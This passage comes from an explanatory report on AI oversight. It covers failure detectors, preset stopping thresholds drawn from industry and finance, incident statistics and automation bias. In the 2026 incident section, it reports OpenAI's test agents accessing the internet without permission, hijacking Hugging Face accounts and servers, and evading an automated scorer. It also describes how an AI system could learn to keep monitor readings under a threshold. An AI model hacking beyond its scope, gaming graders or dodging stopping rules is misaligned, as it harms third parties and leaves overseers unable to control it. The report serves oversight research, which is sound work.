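The published figures vary widely. According to *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026), one detector of silent failures, which uses 16 features of each run, finds up to 98% of them. Another detector, trained on 35,000 synthetic runs, wrongly flagged 66.7% of harmless runs. Even if it caught every attack, it would be only 1.5 times as likely to flag an attack as a harmless run, and the supervisor would do better to ignore it. A third, TraceAegis, performs well but needs labelled templates of normal behaviour for each scenario, which take a lot of work to produce if the system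 does many different things.

A change in behaviour is a good sign of sudden trouble, such as a broken sensor, a hijacked account, an agent stuck in a loop or a bad software update. Slow deterioration is harder to catch this way. If a detector keeps relearning what is normal from recent runs, a system that gets a little worse each week may never look unusual. A system that has been wrong since its first day won't look unusual either, because its errors are part of the baseline.

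False alarms come from rare situations in which unusual behaviour is right. During a storm, for example, the network may need forty switching commands an hour. *LLM4Log* (2026), a review of log analysis with language models, points out that anomaly detection is usually reactive. It identifies an abnormal state but does not necessarily predict whether or when a failure will follow, which the supervisor needs to know.

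### Harm and complaints

Harm is the sign that takes the least expertise to recognise. Anyone can see that a street is dark. Complaints can be even more useful, because the people affected often have information that neither the system nor its overseer has. A patient knows which drug made her ill last time, and a job applicant knows that he holds the licence the software has marked as missing. Gaube and colleagues give the example of a hospital compliance officer who orders a model retrained in response to patients' reports.

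This sign works for any cause of failure, including one nobody foresaw, but it appears only after some of the loss has happened. How much that matters depends on how the harm spreads. If a fault would cut off 50,000 homes in stages over an hour, acting on calls from the first 500 could save most of the others, but if all the homes would lose service at once, the calls would come too late to prevent anything.

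To complain, people also have to know that something has gone wrong and connect it to the system. A rejected applicant sees only her own rejection, which looks the same whether or not the software treated her fairly. An overseer who waits for complaints will therefore hear about visible mistakes that anger the people affected far more often than about other mistakes.

### Test cases with known answers

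A company can mix cases whose answers it already knows into the system's normal work. For the network system, these might be past nights for which engineers have had time to work out which line should have come out of service. The overseer only has to compare the system's answer with the known one, which a clerk could do.

The number of tests needed depends on how often the system fails. If it gets 1% of test cases wrong, 100 tests have a 63% chance of turning up at least one error, and 300 have a 95% chance. If it gets one in 10,000 wrong, it takes about 30,000 tests to reach 95%. Testing can therefore catch a system that has become generally unreliable, but it is likely to miss rare disasters.

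They are also little help with the decision the supervisor faces at two in the morning. Five wrong answers last week would be a reason for the company to suspend the system, and might well be the "reason to consider" that Article 26(5) requires, but the supervisor can't tell from them whether line 4 is wrong too.

A more basic difficulty is that somebody must know the answers. If experts can solve only the easier cases, the tests can't measure how the system does on the harder ones, where the overseer most needs help. Some problems are easier to set than to solve, which offers a partial way round this. Engineers can plant a fault in a simulated network and ask the system to find it. They know where the fault is, even if they could never have found it themselves. This works for diagnosis and some kinds of programming, but it is much less clear how to do it for a strategic plan or a policy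 recommendation. All such testing also depends on the system being unable to tell the tests from real work.

### Outcomes that arrive later

An overseer who can't assess a forecast when it is made can often check it later against what happened, such as whether a borrower repaid a loan. Over enough forecasts, these checks give good evidence of how reliable the system is. If the network system has predicted a 90% chance of overload 200 times, about 180 of those lines should have overloaded.

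In practice, the system's own actions prevent the company from checking some forecasts. Once the system has taken line 4 out of service, no one will find out whether the line would have overloaded. The company can only score the forecasts on which nobody acted, and those may differ from the others. A hospital has the same problem with a model that recommends surgery, since it never sees how the patients who had the operation would have done without it.

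Later outcomes suit what Gaube and colleagues call systemic oversight, as opposed to real-time oversight of single outputs. In systemic oversight, developers monitor many decisions together over days or weeks, and redesign or retrain the system to prevent future harm. Gaube and colleagues give the example of fairness between groups, which cannot be assessed from a single decision. An overseer can count rejections by group without judging any individual applicant, but someone must first decide which groups to count and how large a gap matters.

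This sign comes too late for harm that cannot be undone once the outcome is known. It also misses harm with so many other possible causes that the outcome cannot show whether the system was responsible.

### Disagreement between systems or experts

If two systems answer the same yes-or-no question differently, one of them is wrong, and the supervisor can halt without knowing which. Suppose the network system is wrong in 1% of cases, and the company checks every decision with a second system that is wrong in 5%, with unrelated errors. The two will disagree in 95% of the cases where the network system is wrong and in 5% of those where it is right. That ratio of 19 is better than any monitor's in the table above, and at the same stakes it gives a V of about +0.84. Halting on every disagreement is therefore still worthwhile, even though the second system will be the wrong one in five out of six.

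This depends heavily on the errors being unrelated. If the second system repeats nine in ten of the first one's mistakes, the hit rate falls to 10%. With false alarms still at about 5%, the ratio of hit rate to false alarm rate falls to about 2, which is too low to be useful. Systems trained on the same data may well share mistakes on this scale, and so may engineers who learned from the same textbook, in which case their agreement is weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

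The calculation also assumes a question with one right answer. Two competent engineers will design a substation differently, and the differences don't mean that either design is bad. Telling a harmless difference from a serious one takes much the same expertise as judging the designs, so this sign largely loses its advantage for open-ended work.

### Who noticed the incidents of 2026

The July intrusion at Hugging Face gives some idea of how these signs perform outside a test. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company's software used a language model to separate real security signals from daily noise, and that the correlation between those signals revealed the compromise. Hugging Face had to trust that model, but it didn't have to judge the quality of anything the intruder produced. After the detection, it worked out what the intruder had done from a log of more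 than 17,000 events, but when it published its account on 16 July, it still didn't know which model had driven the attack.

The sign came too late to prevent all the damage. OpenAI's agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Much of this happened within 13 hours, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

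OpenAI had earlier signs than Hugging Face did. In late May, an internal team saw agents in testing reach the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted staff to suspicious activity, which they traced to the agents. The people on call decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. The intrusion began two weeks later, on 11 July. OpenAI has conceded that, in hindsight, some of these signals could have led to an earlier response.

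In May the team saw a plain breach of scope, which anyone who knew the rules could have recognised. Unusual behaviour was probably a less reliable sign of trouble inside OpenAI than at Hugging Face. OpenAI (2026) explains that the evaluation prompted the models to carry out advanced attacks, so staff expected a good deal of alarming activity. The amount of activity was also a problem. According to *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, a Reuters report in The Standard that relies largely on unnamed sources, OpenAI often runs several evaluations at once and employees sometimes struggle to keep up with the data.

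Accounts of how OpenAI learned that its own agents were responsible don't quite match. Reuters' sources say that the company realised only after Hugging Face's post of 16 July, that staff found clues in internal logs on the weekend of 18 and 19 July, and that the two companies first spoke around 20 July. OpenAI said on 21 July that its security team had discovered the activity internally. It also told Reuters that the report contained inaccuracies, but didn't specify them. Both accounts could be true if the post prompted staff to check the logs.

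Other activity took longer to become known. The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* reports that Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, found evidence in September that OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face accounts and begun probing the site as early as 13 May. OpenAI replied that it had already disclosed the 13 May event, but researchers said the probing went beyond what its August report described. Outsiders also found activity affecting a dormant German wiki and RubyGems, a software package repository. OpenAI acknowledged some of the incidents only after others had made them public.

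Axios reports that in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta said that their models, like OpenAI's, had hacked real-world systems during testing before deployment.

In OpenAI's case, the people who noticed trouble often could not switch the agents off. Perez uses the term "epistemic standing" for the question of whose knowledge counts in starting, confirming or contesting a stop. Wiedermann-Moeller argues that catching the May activity at the time could have prevented the July breach. But an outsider who caught it could not have stopped the agents directly and would have depended on someone at OpenAI taking the report seriously.

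Such cases are a poor basis for estimating how often signs of trouble appear, because incidents that nobody notices are never recorded. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a collection by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, includes 18 incidents from METR's own evaluations and 24 from public sources, all of which somebody noticed. Nearly all the episodes above also involve agents gaining unauthorised access, which is the kind of failure that leaves the clearest traces.

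### Harm without an early sign

Suppose the electricity company asks an AI system for engineering advice on running its 400 transformers harder instead of buying more. The transformers normally last about 40 years, but their insulation ages roughly twice as fast for every 6°C of extra heat. The system recommends a higher load and estimates that the hottest part of the insulation will be 2°C warmer on average, which would shorten the transformers' life to about 32 years. The company agrees. But the system has made a mistaken assumption about how heat builds up during long hot spells. The true increase is 6°C, so the transformers will last about 20 years.

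The system stayed within its permissions. It used the files it was given to write the report the company asked for. Its behaviour was also normal. The report took as long as usual, cites the usual standards and resembles dozens of earlier ones that were good.

At first, no one is hurt or loses power. When transformers begin to fail, perhaps ten years later, customers will complain about the power cuts but not the report, because they have never heard of it.

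Testing the system on old studies for which the engineers know how hot the transformers became would not have revealed the problem. The system would have got those studies right, because its assumption holds for the milder summers in those records.

Disagreement offers the best chance of catching the mistake. An outside consultant might arrive at 6°C, but if she learned from the same handbooks as the system, she may make the same assumption. Even if she disagreed, it would not stand out, because specialists differ by a few degrees on estimates like this one when nothing is wrong.

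The remaining sign is later outcomes. Say the company normally loses two transformers a year, and after ten years the faster ageing raises this to four. At the normal rate, four or more would fail in about one year in seven by chance, so the first bad year is very weak evidence. It takes about five such years, with 20 failures instead of the expected 10, before chance becomes an implausible explanation (about 1 in 300).

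Sensors in the windings would have exposed the error in the first summer. But many transformers have sensors only for oil temperature, and the company estimates the other temperatures with a model that may contain the same assumption. Somebody would have had to suspect this particular mistake to pay for sensors in the windings.

Harm can go unnoticed because it is spread thinly, as well as because it comes late. If an AI system advises a government on its benefit rules and a small error costs 200,000 households €3 a month each, hardly any will notice, let alone complain, yet together they lose €7.2 million a year. Monitoring totals could reveal the loss if someone had thought to track the right total. Perez finds that existing legal institutions can stop systems once harm has become visible, but are much weaker at interrupting small harms before they add up.

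For work of this kind, an overseer who can't judge the output is back to stopping the system on hunches, and her authority to stop it is at best useless. Outcomes may eventually give her a reason to stop it, but by then there is less to save. If the electricity company lowers the load again in year fifteen because of the failures, its transformers will already have used up 30 of their 40 years of life.

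## Stopping rules set in advance

Chemical plants and stock exchanges can halt in time even though plant operators can't look inside a running reactor and no one at an exchange knows what shares ought to be worth during a panic. Experts choose a measurement and a threshold beforehand, when they have weeks to argue about them, and crossing the threshold triggers the halt. The person on duty only has to read a number, and often a machine does this instead.

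### Process plants

Suppose a reactor normally runs at a pressure of 10 bar and could rupture above 25. Engineers who have studied how the reaction can run away decide that the plant must cut off the feed at 16 bar, which gives the valve time to close. A safety instrumented system carries out this decision. Sensors measure the pressure, a logic unit compares the readings with the threshold, and a valve shuts off the feed when the pressure reaches 16 bar. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a guide for policymakers, cites such systems as an established form of emergency shutdown.

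The international standard IEC 61511 covers these systems from the first hazard analysis to their removal. A company lists the ways the process could go wrong and works out how reliable each shutdown function has to be. At safety integrity level 1, a function must fail fewer than one in ten of the times it is needed. The limit is one in 100 at level 2 and one in 1,000 at level 3. Staff also have to test the equipment regularly, because a valve that has stood open for two years may stick.

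In a typical design, compressed air holds the valve open against a spring while the logic unit supplies an electric current. If a cable breaks or the power fails, the air escapes and the spring closes the valve, so losing the signal has the same effect as an order to stop. Designers make exceptions where a false alarm would be dangerous. For example, a system that floods a room with carbon dioxide to put out a fire usually needs a live signal before it acts.

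Stopping on every lost signal would cause many needless shutdowns, so plants often install three sensors and act when two agree. If each sensor has a 1% chance of missing a real rise in pressure, and they fail independently, two or more will miss it about 0.03% of the time. The same calculation applies to false readings. Ice in a pipe that feeds all three sensors would remove most of this benefit.

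### Securities markets

US exchanges adopted market-wide trading halts in 1988, after the crash of October 1987. The halts now depend on how far the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, has fallen since the previous day's close, so no one has to decide whether the news justifies the fall. According to *Stock market circuit breakers*, a guide for investors from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a fall of 7% or 13% before 3:25 p.m. stops trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% at any time stops it for the rest of the day.

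The 7% threshold halted trading four times in March 2020. On 16 March the halt came one second after the market opened. According to a New York Stock Exchange filing that the SEC (2021) published, the halts took effect on time in all of the more than 9,000 affected stocks and funds. Staff at CME, a futures exchange, had to halt trading manually after hearing the announcement on a conference call. That took about a minute, and about 4,400 contracts traded in that time.

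The filing concludes that the halts calmed the market without doing harm. But the exchange was arguing for a permanent rule, and nobody can know how prices would have moved on those days without a halt. On three of the four days, the index closed below the level that triggered the halt.

China's circuit breaker lasted four trading days. From January 2016, a move of 5% paused trading for 15 minutes and a move of 7% ended it for the day. The mechanism closed the market twice in its first week, the second time within half an hour of the opening. A spokesman for the regulator conceded that its "negative effect" had "outweighed its positive effect", according to Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016). The thresholds were very low for such a volatile market. BOFIT (2016), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, noted that they would have suspended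 trading 20 times in the previous summer.

The threshold may also have changed how people traded. Investors who see the market nearing a 7% fall have a reason to sell before trading stops, and their selling brings the halt closer. Economists call this the magnet effect, and they disagree about whether it occurred in China. Kim, Suardi and Zhao, in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, found that the halts failed to stabilise the market and made prices slower to adjust to new information.

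The EU also requires a way to stop individual firms' trading programs. Article 12 of *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) obliges firms that trade by algorithm to have a "kill functionality" to immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders. ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017), an official answer from the EU's financial markets authority, explains that a single decision must be enough to withdraw every order, though the mechanism need not be a single button.

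Like the AI Act's stop button, Article 12 provides a means of stopping but doesn't specify what should trigger it. The articles around it do require triggers. Before deploying an algorithm, a firm must set limits on the number of instruments it trades, the price, value and number of its orders, the positions it builds up and the number of venues it uses. Software must block orders outside set limits on price and size, and alert staff within five seconds of unexpected trading. After a set number of repeated executions, the trading system must switch itself off until a designated employee turns it back on. The firm must have a number for each of these limits, but it chooses most of them itself.

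### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, an American broker, lost more than $460 million because it had a limit that wasn't linked to any control. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) reports these findings, which Knight neither admitted nor denied.

Knight had updated the software that sent its orders to the exchanges, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. On that server, the signal for a new function turned on an old one instead. The old function was supposed to stop once an order had been filled, but Knight had moved the code that counted the shares and never retested the function, so the server kept sending orders. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders turned into 4 million trades, which left Knight owning $3.5 billion of some stocks and owing $3.15 billion of others.

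Before the market opened, Knight's system sent a group of employees 97 e-mails that mentioned the error, but the messages weren't designed as alerts and employees generally didn't read them. At the opening, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a limit of $2 million. The monitoring screen didn't display that limit, sounded no alarm and couldn't stop orders. It also lagged when trading was heavy.

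Knight's technicians then tried to find the fault while the system kept trading. They removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which spread the problem to those servers. The SEC concluded that the technicians had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. Knight paid $12 million to settle the charges, according to the SEC (2013).

These people understood trading software far better than the supervisor understands her network system, but their expertise didn't help them in time. A preset limit that cut off orders automatically would have. The unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so they would have passed the account's $2 million limit almost at once. If that limit had cut off the orders, and the loss grew in proportion to the positions, the loss would have been roughly $140,000. The account also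 held other kinds of position, so $2 million may have been too low for an automatic halt, but even a $100 million limit would have stopped the orders within the first minute.

### Clinical trials

In a large drug trial, neither the patients nor their doctors usually know who is taking the drug. An independent monitoring board looks at the results at set times and can recommend stopping the trial. Its members are experts, but they can't tell whether the drug killed or saved any particular patient, so they compare totals between the groups.

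The board looks at the data more than once, which raises the chance of a false alarm. Suppose the drug does nothing and the board tests for a difference at the usual 5% level each time. The chance of a false alarm is 5% with one look, but the chance of at least one is about 14% with five equally spaced looks.

In 1979 the statisticians Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed a set of boundaries that keeps the total at 5%. At each look, the board calculates z, the difference between the two groups divided by the variation that chance would typically produce. It considers stopping if z is beyond the critical value for that look. The last column below shows what these values mean in a trial with two equal groups and 100 deaths between looks.

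| Look | Critical value of z | Two-sided p-value | Split of deaths that reaches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.56 | 0.000005 | 73 to 27 |
| 2 | 3.23 | 0.0013 | 123 to 77 |
| 3 | 2.63 | 0.0084 | 173 to 127 |
| 4 | 2.28 | 0.023 | 223 to 177 |
| 5 | 2.04 | 0.041 | 273 to 227 |

The gap needed to stop the trial is 46 deaths at every look, which is enormous among the first 100 deaths but fairly modest among 500. The boundaries are strict early on because a few patients can produce a lopsided result by luck, and because stopping early leaves slower side effects undetected. Being strict early also makes the final test almost as easy to pass as if the board had looked only once and used a critical value of 1.96.

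Boards often accept weaker evidence for stopping when the drug appears harmful, because giving patients a dangerous drug for another year is worse than abandoning a useless one too soon. They also usually treat the boundaries as guidance. A board may let a trial continue past a boundary if, for example, the deaths don't fit with the other results, so expert judgement still matters in deciding whether to stop.

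### Permission that lapses

In the cases so far, the process runs until something happens to stop it. The alternative is to let it run only while someone keeps renewing its permission. Many trains have a pedal that the driver must hold down or press at intervals, and the brakes come on if she doesn't. Watchdog timers work the same way in computers, restarting a machine that fails to reset them in time. The EU's rule on repeated executions is similar, but the permission runs out after a number of uses instead of a length of time.

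Control of the network might return to the fixed schedule every half hour unless the supervisor presses a key. If she faints or loses her connection, the system stops without her, whereas with an ordinary stop button it would keep running. But the system would also halt needlessly whenever she is late, which matters more where an abrupt shutdown is itself harmful.

But if she is at her desk and can't judge whether line 4 should be out of service, she faces the same question with the key as with the button. She might renew every time, and then the rule protects only against her absence. Or she might refuse on a hunch, which is no better than stopping at random. Half-hourly renewal also means about 17,500 decisions a year, far too many to investigate.

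A renewal based on evidence takes much longer. The American thresholds of 7, 13 and 20% were a pilot scheme whose expiry date the New York Stock Exchange twice extended by a year. To make the case for keeping them, a working group of exchanges and industry advisers met from September 2020 to March 2021 to assess only four halts. An electricity company could carry out a similar review once a year with outside engineers, but the yearly permission would not stop a fault that began the day after the engineers signed it.

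### Choosing a threshold for an AI system

The rule of stopping when the current drifts by 0.2 hertz already works like the pressure limit on a reactor. The supervisor doesn't need to judge line 4 because engineers have looked at past drifts and decided which ones matter. The engineers need the expertise in advance, so she doesn't need it at two in the morning. They have to know which quantity rises when the system does harm, how that quantity behaves when nothing is wrong, and how quickly the fixed schedule can take over. In the terms used earlier, they are choosing the hit rate and the false alarm rate, and the ratio between the two still has to exceed the break-even ratio.

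People who set stopping rules for AI systems have less to go on than those who set them in other fields. A process engineer can use physics and testing to work out when a vessel will burst. O'Brien and Fleming's boundaries for stopping a clinical trial come from probability theory and apply to any drug. But overseers have to learn an AI system's normal behaviour from its records, and an update can make those records obsolete. If the old version issued four commands an hour and the new one issues thirty, a limit of twenty will halt it every night.

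Monitors for AI systems also run checks much more often than a trial board does. An hourly check with a 1% false alarm rate will raise at least one false alarm on about 21% of days if the checks are independent. Engineers can set a higher threshold for each check or require several alarms in a row, as long as the harm develops slowly enough to allow the delay.

Trials also have the advantage of a control group, which shows what would have happened without the drug. The company could do something similar by choosing some districts at random each week to run on the fixed schedule, then comparing the number of power cuts. That would be a reasonable way to catch a system that is worse than no system, though it wouldn't help with judging a single decision.

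How to carry out the halt also needs to be planned. Reactor engineers know which valve to close, but Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji point out that whoever orders an AI shutdown has to match the mechanism to the incident. Someone misusing a commercial model may only need to be cut off from it, while an agent that has escaped its test environment may require several broader measures at once, controlled by different companies. If a threshold doesn't specify the mechanism, the overseer would be left with a difficult technical decision that the rule was supposed to spare her.

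### Failures that the threshold misses

A preset stopping rule works only if the failure shows up in what the rule measures. In March 2005, operators at BP's Texas City refinery overfilled a tower with flammable liquid, and the explosion that followed killed 15 people. The level gauge covered only the bottom few feet of the tower, and its reading was falling while the liquid rose far above that range, so a shutdown rule based on that gauge would not have worked.

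The experts don't have to foresee every cause. Nobody at Knight had imagined an old function running again on one forgotten server, but a limit on the position would have caught it, as it would have caught a typing error or a hacked account. Thresholds on consequences, such as money lost or homes without power, therefore cover more causes than thresholds on particular faults, although they act later. For the transformer advice in the previous section, the company had no such number to watch until the transformers began to fail.

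A badly chosen measure can also improve while the outcome that matters gets worse. In the 1980s, doctors gave certain drugs to heart attack patients to suppress irregular heartbeats, a warning sign of sudden death. The drugs did suppress them, so a stopping rule based on irregular heartbeats would have let the treatment continue. But when investigators counted deaths in a trial, 56 of 730 patients on two of these drugs had died, compared with 22 of 725 on a placebo, and they stopped giving both drugs in 1989.

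Anyone who knows the threshold can also adapt to it, as investors in Shanghai may have done. A trading program with a maximum order size can split one large order into ten, which is one reason the EU requires price limits over a period of time as well as on each order. An AI system can adapt without understanding the rule. If its developers reward it for good results and halts make those results worse, training may favour whatever keeps the reading below the threshold. OpenAI's agents went further in July 2026 and tried to evade the automated scorer that graded them, according to Perez.

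The people who set the threshold have interests too. An electricity company that pays for every halt but for only a small part of the damage from a blackout would prefer a high threshold. The EU's trading rules deal with this partly by requiring that a risk control function also monitor the trading, and that this function not report to the trader. A firm may submit an order its software has blocked only in exceptional circumstances, after risk management has checked the order and a designated person has authorised it.

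### Numerical triggers for AI so far

The trading rules are probably the closest thing to a binding rule that ties a measured value to the halt of a running AI system. They don't mention AI, but they cover any firm that trades by algorithm. In February 2026, ESMA published a briefing for national supervisors that addresses the growing use of AI in trading (ESMA, 2026). According to Macfarlanes' *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence ESMA supervisory briefing*, a law firm's summary, ESMA expects firms to consider in their annual self-assessment how AI influences their algorithms. Unlike the limits in the trading rules, the briefing isn't binding.

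No AI developer, and no regulator writing specifically about AI, appears to have issued a comparable rule in 2025 or 2026. The failed California bill that would have paused a chatbot after two expressions of crisis came close. Developers' published safety frameworks set thresholds, but mostly for what a model can do in tests, and crossing one generally calls for stronger safeguards or a delayed release.

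Rules for restarting AI systems are just as scarce. In finance, American exchanges reopen after a 15-minute halt, and a European trading system stays off until a named employee restarts it. But Perez found that none of the forty AI instruments he reviewed fully specifies when operation may resume. In practice the parties have improvised. After the export-control order of June 2026, for example, Anthropic restored access to its two models in stages, once it had trained a filter that blocked the disputed bypass.

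Software for running AI agents often lets the operator set a maximum number of steps or a spending limit, after which the agent stops. These limits are preset stopping rules and are easy to add, but they depend on how much the agent has done, which is a weak sign of harm. They would stop an agent stuck in a loop, but not a power network system that could black out a town with one command.

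## Whether overseers stop systems when they have the power to

Step limits and automatic cutoffs stop a system without anyone having to act. Most other stops depend on a person acting on a sign of trouble, and people who could stop a machine often leave it running. It is hard to tell how often this happens with AI, because incident records usually show whether someone stopped the system but rarely show why nobody did.

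### What stopped AI systems that caused harm

Perez looked for an answer in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near harms involving AI. He used 80 incidents from the May 2026 version to develop his categories, then had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classify the other 1,400. He excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213.

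Each model recorded what, if anything, stopped the system and whether it could have been stopped. Where the models' answers differed, Perez applied tie-breaking rules or decided the case himself.

| What happened | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A company decided to stop the system | 76 |
| A government agency ordered a stop | 58 |
| A court ordered a stop | 41 |
| A platform or cloud provider cut the system off | 34 |
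| A technical cutoff inside the system worked | 32 |
| No stop, although one was available | 340 |
| No stop, for want of legal or institutional authority | 506 |
| No stop, for want of the technology | 126 |

Nothing stopped the system in 972 incidents, or 80% of the total. Technical cutoffs, the closest thing to the popular idea of a kill switch, account for only 32 of the 241 stops. Most of the other stops were decisions by institutions. Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline within a day in 2016 after it began producing racist messages, and the US aviation regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019 after flight-control software contributed to two fatal crashes.

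Perez doesn't count a withdrawal that comes after the harm is complete, so the 80% doesn't measure how often overseers missed a chance to stop a system. When a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a trailer in 2016 and killed its driver, for example, nothing a company or regulator did afterwards could have counted as a stop.

The database also leaves out most successful stops. Suppose overseers stop 800 of 1,000 harmful operations so early that nobody reports them, and stop another 40 after some damage. The database would contain 200 incidents, only 20% of which were stopped, even though overseers had stopped 84% of all the operations. The database includes some near harms, which would reduce this distortion, but nobody knows how many.

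The classification is unreliable in places. In 80% of incidents the two models agreed on what stopped the system, and in 60% they agreed on whether a stop was feasible. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.46 and 0.32 respectively, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Kappa tends to be low when most cases fall into one category, as they do here. But Perez also re-examined 24 incidents on which the models had agreed, chosen mainly because they were difficult or important, and changed the coding of five.

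The overall share of incidents without a stop is fairly robust. It is 83% among the 677 incidents that both models coded identically, and about 86% if the contested cases are coded the other way. The reasons for not stopping are less certain, especially in the 506 cases attributed to missing authority. Perez's rules treat deepfakes and similar content spread through platforms as a legal gap, and Claude cited that rule in 331 of those cases. Perez acknowledges that someone who gave more weight to how hard it is to screen such content in advance would call many of these gaps technical.

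The pattern reverses for agentic systems like the supervisor's, which Perez defines as systems that pursue an objective over several steps and act on the world with little supervision. The technology was missing in 30 of the 35 cases where a stop for an agentic system was possible but absent. Agentic systems still had the highest rate of stops, at 32% of incidents, compared with 18% for tools that only return an output. Perez can't tell whether this is because people are warier of autonomous systems or because the systems are more dangerous, and the models agreed less often on how autonomous a system was than on what had stopped it. Only two of the 1,213 incidents involved a system resisting a stop, but the records end before the agent attacks of July 2026.

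### Whether anyone knew

Perez treats a stop as available if somebody could have activated it, whether by pressing a switch or by using a legal power. None of the codes he describes records what anyone knew at the time, so an operator who never noticed the harm would get the same code as one who noticed it and carried on. The 340 unused stops seem to bear most directly on the supervisor, but they can't be read as 340 decisions to let a harmful system run.

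The line between "available but not used" and "possible but absent" is also blurred. In 273 of the 972 incidents without a stop, one model assigned the first label and the other assigned the second. Both assigned "possible but absent" in another 469, so they can have agreed on "available but not used" in at most 230. At least 110 of the 340 incidents labeled "available but not used" therefore depend on Perez's tie-breaking rules or his own judgment for that label.

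Perez describes an operator that could have switched off its own system but had no legal duty to do so. Someone coding this case could reasonably record the stop as available, or as absent because nobody could require it. It counts as available here, because the question is whether people use the power they have.

COMPAS is a program that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. American courts used its scores in bail and sentencing decisions for years while researchers documented errors and racial skew. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court heard a challenge and let judges keep using the scores at sentencing, with some cautions. Perez classifies the case as a lack of legal authority, because no institution existed to review or suspend the program. But the court had heard the criticism and could have ended the practice in Wisconsin. The count of 340 therefore probably includes cases in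 which nobody knew of the harm and omits some in which people with power did know.

### Plain signs and unused stops

Aviation comes closer to isolating the decision to stop. During an approach, airline pilots check that the aircraft is at the right speed, on the right path and correctly set up to land. If it isn't by a certain height, the approach is unstable, and airline policies generally require a go-around, in which the crew breaks off the landing and climbs away to try again. The crew can see the deviation on the instruments, has the skill and authority to act, and has a rule to follow.

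Pilots almost always land after an unstable approach rather than abandon the landing and go around. In *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project*, a report for the Flight Safety Foundation, Blajev and Curtis (2017) found that 3.5 to 4% of all approaches are unstable and that only about 3% of those end in a go-around. In 100,000 approaches, up to 4,000 would be unstable, and about 120 of those would end in a go-around. These rates are based partly on a 2011 analysis, so practice may have changed since.

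The 97% who continue are not all making a mistake. Most unstable approaches end in an ordinary landing, and go-arounds carry their own risks. Crews reported that one in ten go-arounds had a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding the aircraft's performance limits. The report acknowledges that the Foundation's own guidance may encourage go-arounds when the danger is very low. A pilot who has landed safely from dozens of slightly fast approaches has some reason to think the criteria are too strict.

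Even so, crews seem to abandon landings too rarely. According to one study of 16 years of runway excursions, in which an aircraft leaves the runway, a go-around could have prevented 83% of them. In another study, of 76 accidents and serious incidents during approach and landing between 1984 and 1997, crews had begun a go-around in only 17%. That figure has the same weakness as Perez's 80%, because flights with a timely go-around usually don't have an accident and so aren't counted. A rule that triggers a go-around when an approach is unstable at a fixed height would also have missed just over half of the landing excursions, because those approaches were stable until the landing itself.

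To find out why crews continue, researchers surveyed 2,340 pilots with a median of 10,000 flying hours. The pilots were not very aware of the risks and didn't consider the go-around criteria realistic. The researchers also found that managers were disengaged from the problem, but the evidence for this was weaker. Only 164 of the 880 visitors to the managers' survey completed it, which the researchers treated as a sign of disengagement, though the managers may just have been busy.

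The escalator death at Davis station in February 2026 is harder to explain by bystanders doubting the danger. More than a dozen commuters passed the trapped man, according to the Albany Advertiser. Perez writes that two people pulled at him briefly before moving on, so those two, at least, understood that he was in trouble. The first call for help came after about twenty minutes. Bystanders are usually less passive than this. Perez cites research on security footage from several countries, in which at least one bystander intervened in nine out of ten public conflicts.

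After the death, the transit authority ran a campaign reminding riders to use the emergency buttons. *Escalator Safety* (2026), advice from the neighbouring City of Cambridge, told people to note where the buttons are as they approach. On 31 July, the same escalator caught a woman's clothing. The person ahead of her pressed the stop button, the television station WHDH (2026) reported, and the woman escaped with a hand injury. According to Perez, this took about two minutes.

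Two incidents can't show that the campaign made the difference. The person who pressed the button was close by and might have pressed it anyway, and many riders would have heard about the earlier death on the news. Still, a campaign could plausibly help when people want to intervene but don't think of the button. Publicity may also encourage misuse. Washington's transit authority long avoided publicising its escalator buttons because it feared that pranksters would press them and make riders fall. It ordered prominent signs only after a rider was strangled by clothing caught in an escalator.

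### Experiments on people who supervise machines

The supervisor spends most of her shift watching for something that doesn't happen, which people do badly. In 1948 the British psychologist Norman Mackworth published an experiment in which young servicemen watched a pointer move around a blank clock face for two hours and pressed a key whenever it jumped twice the usual distance. The double jumps were equally visible throughout, but the servicemen missed about 16% of them in the first half hour and about 26% in the second, after which their performance changed little.

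People miss more targets when targets are rare, even if they aren't tired. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers search cluttered images, loosely modelled on luggage scans, for tools. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Later experiments by the same group suggested that rarity mainly made volunteers less willing to report a tool, and left their ability to tell whether one was there about the same. Some reluctance is sensible when targets are rare, but it becomes a serious problem when one miss does as much damage as dozens of false alarms.

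Automated aids can make people less observant. In 1999 the psychologist Linda Skitka and two colleagues gave students a simulated flying task, which some performed with an aid that announced problems and recommended actions. All the students also had gauges, which the researchers told them were completely reliable. When the aid failed to announce a problem, students who had it responded 59% of the time, while those without it responded to the same problems 97% of the time. When the aid recommended an action that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time. These two errors are the usual forms of automation bias.

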